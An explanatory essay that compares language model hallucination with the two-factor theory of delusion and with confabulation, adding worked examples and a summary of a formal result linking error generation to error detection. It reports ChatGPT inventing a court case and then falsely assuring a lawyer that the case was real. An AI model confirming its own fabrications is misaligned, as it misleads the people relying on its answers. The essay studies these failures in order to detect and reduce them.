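# Generation failure and evaluation failure in language model hallucination

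## The two-factor account of delusion and the basics of hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Its false statements tend to be fluent and specific (a date, a quotation, an article under a real scholar's name), and their wording often doesn't distinguish them from its true ones.

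A lawsuit in New York produced a well-known example in 2023. Lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a nonexistent case cited with a volume, a page number and a year. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT's reply was that it was, and that it could be found in the standard legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

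ChatGPT first produced a false citation, then falsely confirmed it when asked a question that could have exposed the error. The difference between these failures matters for reducing hallucinations, because a model that produces bad answers may need a different repair from one that fails to catch them. Since the late 1990s, a group of psychologists and philosophers has explained delusions by a similar pair of faults. Their theory, the two-factor account, includes a method for telling the faults apart.

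### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A simple procedure then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until a token that marks the end comes up. If *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

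P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks when a minor nineteenth-century composer was born, and only a handful of the texts the model learned from mention her. The answer may begin "She was born in", as many biographical sentences do, and nearly all the probability then falls on years. It may be spread thinly, with a hypothetical 8% on 1847, 7% on 1851, and 2 or 3% on each of a few dozen others. If the procedure takes the most probable year, the user reads "She was born in 1847". The sentence would be the same if the model had given that year a probability of 99%, so its wording doesn't show how uncertain the prediction was.

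These probabilities also don't measure truth. If a true answer can be phrased in ten ways, its probability is split among ten strings of tokens, while a popular misconception can be a very probable continuation. No step in the cycle compares the finished sentence with a record of the facts, but a check can be introduced in other ways. Training can make "I don't know" the most likely reply when the model has little information. The model can also write a draft and check it before giving a final answer, or a second program can check the draft.

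A *candidate* is an answer that a model could give, or has drafted, but has not yet given as its final answer. A *generation failure* occurs when the model's leading candidate is false. An *evaluation failure* occurs when a false candidate becomes the final answer, either because no check ran, because a check misjudged the candidate, or because a check judged it correctly but had no effect on the output. If the composer was born in 1851, then 1847 was a generation failure, and the failure to stop it before it reached the user was an evaluation failure. With *Varghese*, the lawyer's question was a kind of check, but the answer to it was wrong.

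Almost any hallucination that reaches a user involves both failures under these definitions, so the distinction explains little until someone can observe one failure without the other. Researchers studying delusion had the same problem, and they got around it by studying a rare disorder that affects how people recognise others.

### Capgras delusion and the missing response

Psychiatrists call a false percept a hallucination and a false belief a delusion, and a person can have the first without the second. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay point out in *Delusional Belief* (2011) that many patients with Lewy body dementia see things that are not there and correctly attribute this to a brain disease. Language model hallucinations are false assertions, so they are closer to what a psychiatrist would call a delusion or a confabulation.

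Coltheart and colleagues base their theory on two questions. What brought the delusional idea to mind? Why does the patient accept it, when it is usually bizarre and much evidence contradicts it? They confine the theory to monothematic delusions, in which a patient holds one false belief, or a few on a single theme, and may otherwise think normally.

Most of the argument is based on Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor, a double or a robot has replaced someone close. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a British teacher, Alan Davies, who believed after a car crash that his wife Christine had died in it and that the woman living with him was somebody else. Patients like Davies can still recognise faces, and they see that the "impostor" looks like the person they know.

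Hadyn Ellis and Andy Young proposed in 1990 that Capgras delusion is the mirror image of prosopagnosia, a disorder in which people can no longer consciously recognise familiar faces. Some people with prosopagnosia still react physically to faces they cannot place. Ellis and Young suggested that Capgras patients might consciously recognise a face but lack the physical reaction. This can be tested by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. A familiar face normally arouses the viewer a little, which pushes sweat up the ducts of the skin and makes the skin slightly more conductive. Two electrodes on the fingers register the change, which peaks between one and five seconds after the face appears.

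Ellis, Young, Quayle and colleagues, in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), ran the test on five people with the delusion, five psychiatric patients without it and five members of the public. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to famous faces than to unfamiliar ones. The Capgras patients did not, although they recognised every famous face in the experiment. The psychiatric comparison patients also had delusions, though not about anyone's identity, so being deluded does not by itself abolish the response. The Capgras patients reacted to a repeated loud tone as much as healthy people did, so their autonomic nervous system, which governs sweating and other involuntary reactions, was working. Face recognition and the capacity for arousal were both intact, but the connection between them was lost.

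The study had only five patients, but others have found the same thing. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran tested a man who believed, after a car accident, that impostors had replaced his parents, and his skin responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces did not differ either. He seemed not to have this belief when he spoke to his parents on the telephone. In 2007 Brighetti and colleagues showed a single patient the faces of the family members the delusion was about, and this patient also lacked the extra response to familiar faces.

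The content of the delusion follows naturally from this. A man sees a woman with his wife's face but does not have the response that seeing his wife ought to produce. Since strangers do not produce that response, "This is not my wife" would explain its absence.

Coltheart and colleagues treat that step as an abductive inference, a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described. Someone observes a surprising fact D. If some proposition P were true, D would be expected, so there is reason only to suspect that P is true. The inference is legitimate even if P is implausible or impossible, as long as P would make D unsurprising. The result is a hypothesis, which they call a candidate for belief, and it must pass evaluation before it becomes a belief.

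They are drawn to the view that this evaluation follows Bayesian principles, which makes the division of labour easy to write down. For two rival hypotheses, "impostor" and "wife", and the missing response D:

P(impostor | D) / P(wife | D) = [P(D | impostor) / P(D | wife)] × [P(impostor) / P(wife)]

The abductive step uses only the first ratio on the right, which compares how well each hypothesis predicts the surprising observation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the missing response is 900 times more likely if the woman is an impostor than if she is the real wife, and that the prior odds of someone's wife having been replaced by a perfect double are one in a million. The product is 0.0009, or about 1,100 to one against the impostor. The impostor hypothesis should therefore be rejected even though it explains the missing response very well. The wife's protests, her memories of the marriage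 and the assurances of friends and doctors count further against it.

### The argument for a second fault

William James suggested in 1890 that many delusions are theories patients invent to explain their bodily sensations. The psychologist Brendan Maher took up the idea in 1974 and added that the patients' reasoning is essentially the same as anyone else's, scientists included. This is a one-factor theory because it attributes delusions to a single abnormality, the strange experience.

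If losing the bodily response to familiar faces were enough to cause Capgras delusion, everyone who lost it would develop the delusion. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal region, which lies low down and near the midline. They identified familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from strangers'. *From the internal lexicon to delusional belief* (Coltheart, 2014), which counts five patients, reports that they were not deluded and still recognised their relatives as their relatives.

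Coltheart finds it hard to believe that the missing response merely accompanies the delusion, because it fits the delusion's content so closely. If the missing response contributes to the delusion but is not enough to cause it, Capgras patients must have something else wrong with them. He and his collaborators think this second fault is in the system that evaluates candidate beliefs. On their account, the idea "that is not my spouse" occurs to both groups of patients, but the frontal patients reject it while the Capgras patients adopt it.

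Coltheart and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for investigating any monothematic delusion. An investigator first finds an impairment that would give the patient something odd to explain, then shows that the delusional belief would explain it. The next step is to look for people who have the same impairment but no delusion, since only they justify the claim that a second fault is necessary. The last step is to look for damage in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the side of the right frontal lobe, where Coltheart and colleagues suspect that belief evaluation goes wrong. The first fault should vary between delusions, because it determines what the belief is about, while the second should always be the same.

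| Delusion | Proposed first fault | People with that fault and no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras: an impostor has replaced someone close | No extra autonomic response to familiar faces (measured) | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| Cotard: "I am dead" | Little autonomic response to anything (speculative) | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Fregoli: familiar people in disguise are following me | Too strong a response to strangers' faces (speculative) | A patient with left-hemisphere damage to whom strangers looked highly familiar |
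| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger | Impaired face perception in one patient; in another, treating mirrors as windows (both found on testing) | Other patients with either impairment |
| Somatoparaphrenia: my left arm belongs to someone else | A paralysed left limb (observed) | Many people with the same paralysis after a stroke or injury |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. When Coltheart and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured the proposed first fault in Cotard or Fregoli delusion. They acknowledge this and add that normal skin responses in such patients would directly falsify their account. The evidence for the mirror case is stronger. One of its two patients, known as TH, was shown objects held over his shoulder that he could see only in the mirror, and he kept reaching into or around the mirror to touch them. TH took a mirror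 to be a hole in the wall, so the man he saw through it had to be in another room and therefore someone else.

Finding people who have the first fault without the delusion shows that the first fault is not enough to cause it, but not what else is needed. The missing factor involves evaluation almost by definition, because, as Coltheart notes, a belief counts as delusional only if the person ought to accept strong evidence against it and does not. The further claim that the same damaged system is responsible in every case is empirical, and the anatomical evidence for it was patchy. Tests on the two mirror patients pointed to the right hemisphere but did not show where in it. People with somatoparaphrenia have right-hemisphere damage anyway, because that is what paralyses the limb. Some philosophers reject the second factor altogether, although *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*,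 which one of them co-wrote, concedes that the two-factor approach is probably the current orthodoxy.

### Where evaluation breaks down

For years, proponents of the theory described the second factor only in general terms, as a failure to evaluate hypotheses. In *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs* (2021), Max Coltheart and the philosopher Martin Davies tried to be more specific. They developed Peirce's idea into an explicit eight-step model of how anyone, deluded or not, gets from a surprise to a new belief. In the first step, the person observes something unexpected. In steps two to four, they generate a hypothesis: an idea comes to mind, they consider whether it would explain the event if it were true, and they decide whether it is worth pursuing. In steps five to seven, they evaluate the hypothesis by testing its predictions through experiment, through observation, or against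 what they already know. In step eight, they accept it.

In a companion paper, *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*, Coltheart and Davies (2021) applied the model to a range of delusions and placed the fault at step seven, where predictions of the hypothesis are compared with the relevant evidence. For example, if the woman in the kitchen is an impostor, she should not know what was said on the honeymoon. When she does know, a healthy person drops the hypothesis, but a deluded person keeps it. In this version of the account, the second factor is a failure to reject hypotheses when evidence disconfirms them.

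This is narrower and more useful than "impaired reasoning". It does not imply a fault in generation, since the patient may have been right to consider the idea. It also separates weighing evidence from getting it. The patient hears his wife's protests and his friends' explanations, but they do not change his belief. The model also allows for another kind of failure. Peirce acknowledged that a hypothesis can go straight from generation to acceptance without being evaluated. Someone who skips the test and someone who runs it but disregards the result end up with the same false belief, so an observer who hears only the belief cannot tell which happened.

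### Confabulation

Confabulation is a second clinical condition in which people sincerely assert false things, and in some ways it resembles language model hallucination even more than delusion does. It is traditionally defined as the unintentional falsification of memory by someone whose memory is impaired by organic illness or injury. A patient asked about yesterday may describe in detail a business trip that never took place.

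Hirstein, the philosopher who had tested the man with the replaced parents, wrote the first book-length study of confabulation, *Brain Fiction*. In his view, people confabulate when their brain no longer screens answers as it normally would, so they take an invented answer for a real one. He concludes that constructing a plausible-sounding response and checking it are separate abilities in the human brain. In healthy people, the two interact in what he calls an inner dialogue. A confabulating patient can still construct responses but has lost the ability to check them.

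If so, confabulation and delusion might share their second fault but differ in the first, with the bad material coming from memory in confabulation and from perception or emotion in delusion. Turner and Coltheart (2010) argue for this in *Confabulation and delusion*. Both kinds of patient may hold their claims with conviction, resist counter-evidence and seem strangely unconcerned about what they are saying. Turner and Coltheart propose that the check has two stages. An unconscious process tags suspect content as needing verification, and separate conscious processes then examine the tagged content.

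With a tagging stage, a check can fail in two ways. If the tag never appears, a person whose conscious evaluation is intact will still assert falsehoods, because the false memory feels like any other and nothing prompts the evaluation to begin. Another person may sense that something is wrong but be unable to do anything useful with that sense. Turner and Coltheart offer the model as a framework to guide experiments. Their proposal that the two conditions share a deficit starts from a resemblance between them, which is fairly weak evidence of a common mechanism.

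Direct evidence about the check is hard to get from ordinary conversation with patients, because a patient who says something false has first retrieved it, and the retrieval may have been at fault. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying the false statement themselves. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reports an experiment that does this using the semantic illusion. Participants judge whether statements are true, and some of the statements contain a wrong name or word. The standard example is about the animals that Moses brought onto the Ark. Healthy people often accept it, although they know that it was Noah.

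The experiment compared patients who confabulated, patients who did not, and healthy controls. The main variable was how closely the wrong word in a sentence was related to the right one. Some items used a closely related word, such as Moses in place of Noah, who are both Old Testament patriarchs with stories about water. Others used less related words, including some with no relation at all. Because participants only had to verify a sentence, the task placed little demand on the stage of memory retrieval before an answer, when a person works out what to search for. It mostly tested the monitoring that comes after an answer.

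In all groups, the illusion varied with how close the substitute was to the original word. Both patient groups had more trouble than the controls with related words, so this difficulty is not specific to confabulation. Only the confabulating patients accepted unrelated words more often than normal. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* explains this pattern with two monitoring processes that operate after retrieval, which would fit an arrangement where one can fail while the other still partly works.

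This evidence supports separating production from checking better than a clinical description does, because the patients did not make up the errors they endorsed. It also makes it harder to treat the check as either present or absent. Healthy adults who know the story of Noah fail to notice when Moses is named in his place, so knowing the right answer does not guarantee catching a wrong one. A check that catches gross errors may be of little use against errors close to the truth.

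## Where the comparison with language models holds and where it breaks

To apply the two-factor account to a language model, each part needs a counterpart in the model. The patient's odd idea corresponds to a false candidate answer, such as 1847 as the composer's year of birth. Belief evaluation corresponds to whatever judges that candidate before the model gives it as the answer. The missing skin response has the loosest counterpart. In Capgras delusion, it explains why the patient thinks of an impostor in particular. The counterpart in a model is whatever made 1847 slightly more probable than 1851, perhaps thin coverage in the training text or a better-known composer with a similar name.

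Clinical writers usually treat the second factor as one fault. For language models, it is useful to distinguish the three kinds of evaluation failure because they need different repairs. A model with no check needs one, a model with a poor check needs a better one, and a model with a good check that doesn't affect the answer needs a way to use it.

### Three ways a false candidate gets through

In the simplest case, no check runs on the model's answer. An experimenter could test for this by adding a check and seeing whether it catches the error. They would also need to show that nothing in the model marked the answer as doubtful the first time. This is hard to establish, because an experimenter who finds no such signal may have looked in the wrong place.

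A model may also run a check and still accept a false answer. An experimenter can test for this by borrowing the method of the Moses experiment and giving the model a mixture of true and false answers that it did not write. If the model accepts the false answers about as often as the true ones, its check is poor, even if the model is good at producing answers.

In the remaining case, the check correctly identifies an answer as false, but the model gives it anyway. This is sometimes visible to a reader, as when a model's written reasoning describes a date as doubtful but its final answer gives the date without qualification. More often, an experimenter would have to look inside the model for a signal that separates false candidates from true ones, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the answer changes. Finding the signal isn't enough, because a pattern in a model's internal activity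 may have no influence on what the model writes. It is debatable whether a pattern without that influence counts as a check.

Some delusional patients seem to be in this position. Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, reports that Andy Young asked people with Capgras delusion how they would react if he told them that an impostor had replaced his wife. They often answered that it would be unbelievable or absurd, or a sign that he had gone mad. When asked about her beating heart, a patient known as JK, who believed that she was dead, replied that since she was dead, a heartbeat could not be a sign of life. She conceded that other people would find this hard to believe. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021), in *The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions*, observe that such patients can evidently process information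 about a belief's plausibility but do not act on it.

Nie also cites a study in which people with schizophrenia easily recognised other patients' delusions as symptoms of illness but did not apply the same standard to their own. If something similar is true of language models, a check that performs well on answers from other sources could still fail on the model's own answers, so an experimenter needs to test it on both.

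### An invented example with 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 300 wrong. The experimenter then shows the model each question with the answer it gave and asks whether that answer is correct.

| First answer | Model rejects it when asked again | Model accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Right | 70 | 630 | 700 |
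| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The model in the table rejected 180 of its 300 wrong answers, or 60%, but this figure alone doesn't show that it can detect errors. A model that rejected 60% of its answers at random would also be expected to reject 180 of the wrong ones, along with 420 of the 700 right ones. The model in the table rejected only 70 of the right ones, or 10%. The difference between 60% and 10% is the evidence that its second judgement is related to whether an answer is correct.

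The check's usefulness also depends on its false alarms. If the model withholds every answer the check rejects, 750 answers remain and 120 of them are wrong, so the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 30% to 16%. With the random rejector, 400 answers would remain, 120 of them wrong, and the error rate would stay at 30%. But the better check also withholds 70 correct answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a withheld answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Without the check the model scores 700 − 300*c*, and with it 630 − 120*c*. The check improves the score only if 180*c* is greater than 70, so *c* must be above about 0.39. A doctor looking up a dose would set *c* far higher than that. In a quiz with no penalty for guessing, the check would lower the score.

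The 180 rejected errors leave open whether the model "knew" these answers were wrong when it gave them. The experimenter's second question was itself a check, and it may have been the first one that ran. Or the model may have run a check while composing the answer, and that check may have gone wrong, perhaps because it had to judge an unfinished sentence, while the later check had the whole answer. Or the model's internal state may have marked the answer as doubtful from the start without affecting the output. Any of these explanations, or a mixture of them, would produce the same table.

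The 120 errors that the model accepted are a little more informative, because the second check did run on them and gave the wrong verdict. Even so, the model could have had an accurate internal signal both times without it affecting what it wrote. To find out, an experimenter would have to record the model's internal state during the first answer and see whether it differed between the 180 false answers and the 630 correct answers that the model later accepted. If it did, and if amplifying the difference turned the false answers into "I don't know", that would be good evidence of a sound verdict with too little influence on the answer. If it did not, a missing or mistaken check would become more likely.

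### Published comparisons with psychiatric disorders

Several writers have compared the errors of language models to psychiatric symptoms, but they disagree about which symptom to choose. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that a more precise metaphor could help people understand these systems and might suggest ways to develop them. Their metaphor draws on the two halves of the brain. When the right hemisphere does less monitoring, the left produces fluent stories that take too little account of context.

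De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation" for chatbots and keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or the speaker unclear, but it at least has a signal to misinterpret. A chatbot with little information about a composer has no such signal and fills the gap with something plausible, much as a patient with a damaged memory might. In the Moses question, one of the paper's examples, people and language models are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and both may confidently answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

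Like Hirstein, they trace confabulation to a failed check, in their case by an "editor" that compares a retrieved item with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task at hand. They say language models have no built-in fact-checking and no awareness of whether an output is true. In their view, people and models behave alike, since both fill gaps and produce something coherent, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They exclude mistakes that a model repeats from its training text, because they consider the model misinformed in those cases rather than confabulating. This distinction is useful within generation failure, because a check that relies on the same mistaken memory will probably miss the mistake.

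Minoru Matsui's *Large Language Models as Inadvertent Models of Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (April 2026) makes a bolder comparison. Discourse Depot's *Deconstruct* (2026), a machine-written analysis of the paper's metaphors, quotes its central claims. Matsui argues that a model that invents a citation is not breaking an internal rule of truthfulness, because it lacks the operations that would make truth a constraint on its output. In Matsui's account, both the model and the disease involve a breakdown in "reality endorsement", the step at which a person accepts some content as real. The likeness is strictly structural, and Matsui does not suggest that models share the patients' experience.

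This is close to the two-factor account, with fluent production as one factor and a missing endorsement step as the other. Lewy body dementia is a poor example, though, because many patients correctly attribute their visual hallucinations to the disease and so seem to have a working endorsement step. They resemble a model that drafts a false answer and then rejects it. A patient who confabulates is a better match for a model that gives the false answer.

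*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) does not discuss diagnosis, but it also places the main fault after generation. It divides a model's output into statements backed by evidence in front of the model, such as a document or a calculation, and statements that come only from what it learned in training. Both are necessary, and people also produce ideas before the evidence has settled the matter. The failure occurs when the model presents the second kind of statement as if it were the first. This agrees with Peirce's view that there is nothing wrong with entertaining an unlikely hypothesis. However, a statement can be true without such evidence. A model can correctly name the capital of France with no document in front of it, so a check that stopped every unsupported statement would produce many false alarms.

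*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the term "delusion" and uses it for false answers given with high confidence. It cites work by Zhao and colleagues on planning agents that have separate parts for proposing targets and estimating their worth.

### Ordinary operation, standing beliefs and missing checks

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett define a factor in the clinical theory as something that differs between people who have delusions and people who don't. They distinguish two ways a factor might be abnormal. It might be statistically unusual, or it might be a malfunction, meaning that some part of the mind is not doing what evolution selected it to do. Neither idea transfers easily to a language model. When a model invents a birth year, it uses the same weights and the same token-by-token procedure as when it gets one right, so nothing has malfunctioned, and there is no normally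 functioning model to compare it with.

With a language model, a researcher can compare answers instead of patients. The frontal patients of Tranel and colleagues lacked the skin response but were not deluded. Their equivalent would be questions on which the model's leading candidate is false but the model corrects itself or declines to answer. If such questions exist, something stops false candidates at least some of the time, and a researcher can look for what distinguishes these questions from those on which the model gives the false answer. This evidence is better in one respect than what a neurologist can get from brain injuries, which are accidental and rarely damage only one function. A researcher with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times and change one component between runs. De Boer and colleagues count this kind of manipulation among the benefits that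 AI might bring to psychiatry.

Belief is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. A person with Capgras delusion may hold the belief for years despite evidence from friends and doctors, and this persistence persuades many theorists that evaluation has failed. Matsui writes that for a model "there is no enduring proposition", only a distribution over possible next tokens, and that models lack built-in mechanisms for treating what they have said as a commitment. For example, if the program picks tokens at random, it may give the composer's year of birth as 1847 in one conversation and 1851 in the next without any change in belief.

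Matsui's claim seems too strong if it means that nothing persists. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and some false answers are so probable that the model will give them nearly every time. Within a conversation, the model predicts each new sentence from text that includes the earlier ones. ChatGPT had already supplied *Varghese* when it gave its assurance that the case was real. This doesn't show that the model resists evidence as a patient does, which would require testing whether it changes its answer when someone shows it a court's database. Philosophers also disagree about whether patients' delusions are beliefs. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett treat them as beliefs but acknowledge that several others do not. The division between generation and evaluation does not require beliefs, since it needs only a candidate and some way for a judgement to affect what happens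 to it.

The word "failure" also suggests that a check used to work, or was meant to. On the two-factor account, a patient with Capgras delusion once had a working system of belief evaluation, but a model trained only to continue text may never have had one. For such a model, the first possible evaluation failure, that no check ran, is the normal condition rather than a breakdown. De Boer and colleagues state that models have no built-in check, but they qualify this. They credit GPT-4 and GPT-5 with rudimentary self-monitoring that depends heavily on the prompt, and they note that a model connected to a source of documents can ground its answers in them. Deciding whether a given model has a check therefore requires looking at that model and how its developers trained it, not just at next-token prediction in general.

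Confabulation avoids some of these difficulties. It requires no anomalous experience or single theme, and it concerns what someone says in answer to a question, which is all that most studies of language models observe. It also fits a false answer that appears once and is never repeated. The delusion literature is stronger on method, because researchers have spent decades debating what kind of evidence would justify positing a second fault, and several of their disagreements bear directly on language models.

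### Disputes over the second factor

Defenders of Brendan Maher's one-factor theory think that an abnormal experience is enough to cause a delusion. Maher argued that the experiences behind delusions are more intense and last longer than those other people dismiss. He cited experiments that Torsten Nielsen published in 1963, in which participants saw a hand that did not always move as their own did. Only two of the 28 guessed that it was artificial. Others offered explanations such as magnetism, hypnosis or control by an outside force. Maher reasoned that if healthy people come up with these ideas after a short, harmless trick, months of a stranger and more intense experience might produce a delusion without any fault in reasoning.

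Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett add that a normal response to an experience need not be rational, or the same in everybody. The frontal patients would then be people who responded differently, and they would not prove that deluded patients have a second abnormality. It is also uncertain that the two groups have the same experience. Their brain damage tends to be in different places, and we cannot tell from a flat skin response what it is like for a patient to look at his wife. The proposed second faults also have problems. In one well-known task, participants draw beads from a jar and decide whether it holds 85 red beads and 15 yellow or the opposite mixture. People with delusions decide after fewer beads than healthy participants. By Bayes' rule, however, their choices were on average closer to the ideal and the healthy participants were too cautious, so deciding early is not clear evidence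 of a bias. Damage to belief evaluation is also a weak explanation, since some patients eventually give up the delusion and others have no detectable damage of the required kind.

Nie replies that nobody has shown that the experiences of deluded and non-deluded patients differ in the way Maher's theory requires. Even a very intense experience would not explain why a patient chooses one hypothesis over another. A man who feels nothing on seeing his wife could conclude that he no longer loves her, or that something has happened to his brain, and both are far more likely than an impostor. Nie also objects to the defence that deluded reasoning falls within the normal range. Unless someone says where that range ends, a critic could argue in the same way that the strange experience is normal too, which would leave no factors. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett compare delusions to conspiracy theories,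 which resist evidence although few people regard their believers as ill. But conspiracy theorists explain contrary evidence away, often as the work of the conspirators, whereas patients with delusions frequently recognise that the evidence is contrary and go on believing.

I would say Nie has the stronger argument about patients if the evidence were better, but there are few frontal patients and the quality of their experience is unknown.

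Applied to language models, the one-factor theory implies that a reasonable checking procedure will approve a false answer if the evidence it uses contains the same error. If training has left a model with 1847 as the composer's birth year, a check that correctly compares the answer with that memory will confirm it. An experimenter can test for this by giving the check an independent source with the correct date, such as a page from a biographical dictionary. The problem was in the evidence if the model now rejects 1847, and is in the checking if the model still accepts it.

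Ryan McKay accepts that there is a second factor but rejects Coltheart and colleagues' proposal that it is an inability to take in evidence against the delusion. According to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, he finds it odd that a patient could absorb the abnormal experience but not the contrary evidence that follows it. He suggests instead a bias towards "explanatory adequacy", in which people give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the experience and too little to how improbable it was beforehand.

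The earlier calculation, also with invented figures, shows how large the bias would have to be. The missing response favoured the impostor by 900 to one, against prior odds of one in a million. One way to discount the prior odds is to raise them to a power *w*, where *w* = 1 gives them their full weight and *w* = 0 ignores them:

Biased odds = 900 × (1/1,000,000)*ʷ*

At *w* = 0.5 the result rises from 0.0009 to 0.9, which is almost even, and at *w* = 0.4 the impostor hypothesis is favoured by 3.6 to one. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett object that "I have Capgras delusion" would also explain the missing response, so a preference for good explanations does not by itself favour the impostor hypothesis. They think a bias towards what experience seems to reveal would fit better, though they doubt that this covers every delusion either. A check on a language model's answers could have a weakness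 like the one McKay describes if it favoured answers for fitting the question. *Varghese* was the kind of case the lawyers wanted, so a check for relevance alone would have approved it.

Researchers who explain delusions by prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain expects and what it receives, also challenge the two-factor theory. They propose that faulty error signals force a person to revise correct beliefs, and that further faulty signals sustain the new ones. Corlett, a leading proponent, challenged the two-factor theory in 2019 and reopened the question of the frontal patients, and McKay defended the theory in the same journal. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* describes the prediction-error account as a one-factor theory, in that one disrupted process may be enough, but considers the conflict more apparent than real because the two theories work at different levels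 of explanation. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* also argues that they can be integrated. In one hybrid, an abnormal prediction error underlies the first factor, and the second arises because the brain overestimates how precise that error signal is.

The possibility of a shared cause matters even more for a language model, because the same weights may both produce an answer and judge it. The clinical evidence would not rule out a shared cause, since, as Nie notes, the argument from the frontal patients does not show whether the two faults are independent. To show that generation and evaluation can fail separately in a model, a researcher would want to change each without changing the other.

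The last difficulty is explaining why a general fault in belief evaluation should leave a patient with only one delusion. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* points out that a reasoning bias ought to affect beliefs on every subject, yet several patients are strikingly normal outside their delusion. Two-factor theorists can answer that a weak check does no visible harm until it is repeatedly given a bad candidate belief, and that only the abnormal experience supplies one repeatedly. This doesn't fully explain why one patient, RY, thought that his father was an impostor but not other people he knew well. RY had distrusted his father before the accident, and Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett take this as a sign that ordinary motives explain part of what the second factor is meant to explain.

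Language models don't raise the same puzzle, because their false candidates turn up on every subject. But the two-factor reply implies that a model's error rates can differ widely between subjects even when its check works equally well on all of them. Suppose the check stops 60% of false candidates whatever the topic. If 1% of the model's candidates about capital cities are false, 0.4% of its answers about them will be wrong. If 60% of its candidates about minor composers are false, the figure will be 24%, which is sixty times as high.

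## Mathematical results linking the production of errors to their detection

A language model that uses the same weights to produce an answer and to judge it may fail at both for the same reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved an inequality that connects the two abilities. They start from the idea that producing a valid answer implicitly involves deciding whether each possible answer is valid. A model that can't separate true statements from false ones should therefore be expected to produce false ones.

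The inequality matters most for base models. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first produce a base model through pretraining, in which the model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into something like ChatGPT, often to reduce hallucinations.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Take a set of plausible strings, such as every statement of the form "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April". Some are valid and the rest are errors. Call the two sets V and E, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Training text follows a probability distribution p, and Kalai and colleagues assume that it contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. The base model is a second distribution, p̂, which approximates the first. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

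err = p̂(E)

In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier sees only a string and has to label it valid or invalid. The string is equally likely to be a valid one drawn from the training distribution or an error picked uniformly at random. A classifier that always gives the same label is therefore wrong half the time.

Kalai and colleagues build their classifier out of the base model's own probabilities. It labels a string *x* valid if p̂(*x*) is greater than 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The share of test strings it mislabels is err_iiv. Their Corollary 1 holds for any base model, provided the training text is free of errors:

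err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of calibration. If A is the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

δ is the gap between how often the model's output falls in A and how often training text does. Requiring δ to be small is similar to requiring that rain fall as often as a weather forecaster predicts on average. This standard is low, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every string the same probability has δ = 0.

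The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because the test draws it with that probability. The model gives the same string a probability above 1/|E|, so the string adds more than twice as much to err.

The other mistake is to reject valid strings. Suppose the rejected strings make up 20% of training text, which adds 0.1 to err_iiv. If δ is zero, the model must also put 20% of its probability on strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for very little of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

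Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. Pretraining lowers a loss, the average of −log p̂(*x*) over training text. If we multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor *s* and rescale so that the total is one, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has size δ. When δ is not zero, a slight change in *s* would lower the loss, so training still has an easy improvement to make. OpenAI's measurements fit this explanation, since GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. However, OpenAI took those measurements on a multiple-choice exam with four options, where calibration is much easier to check than in free text.

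### One birthday under four models

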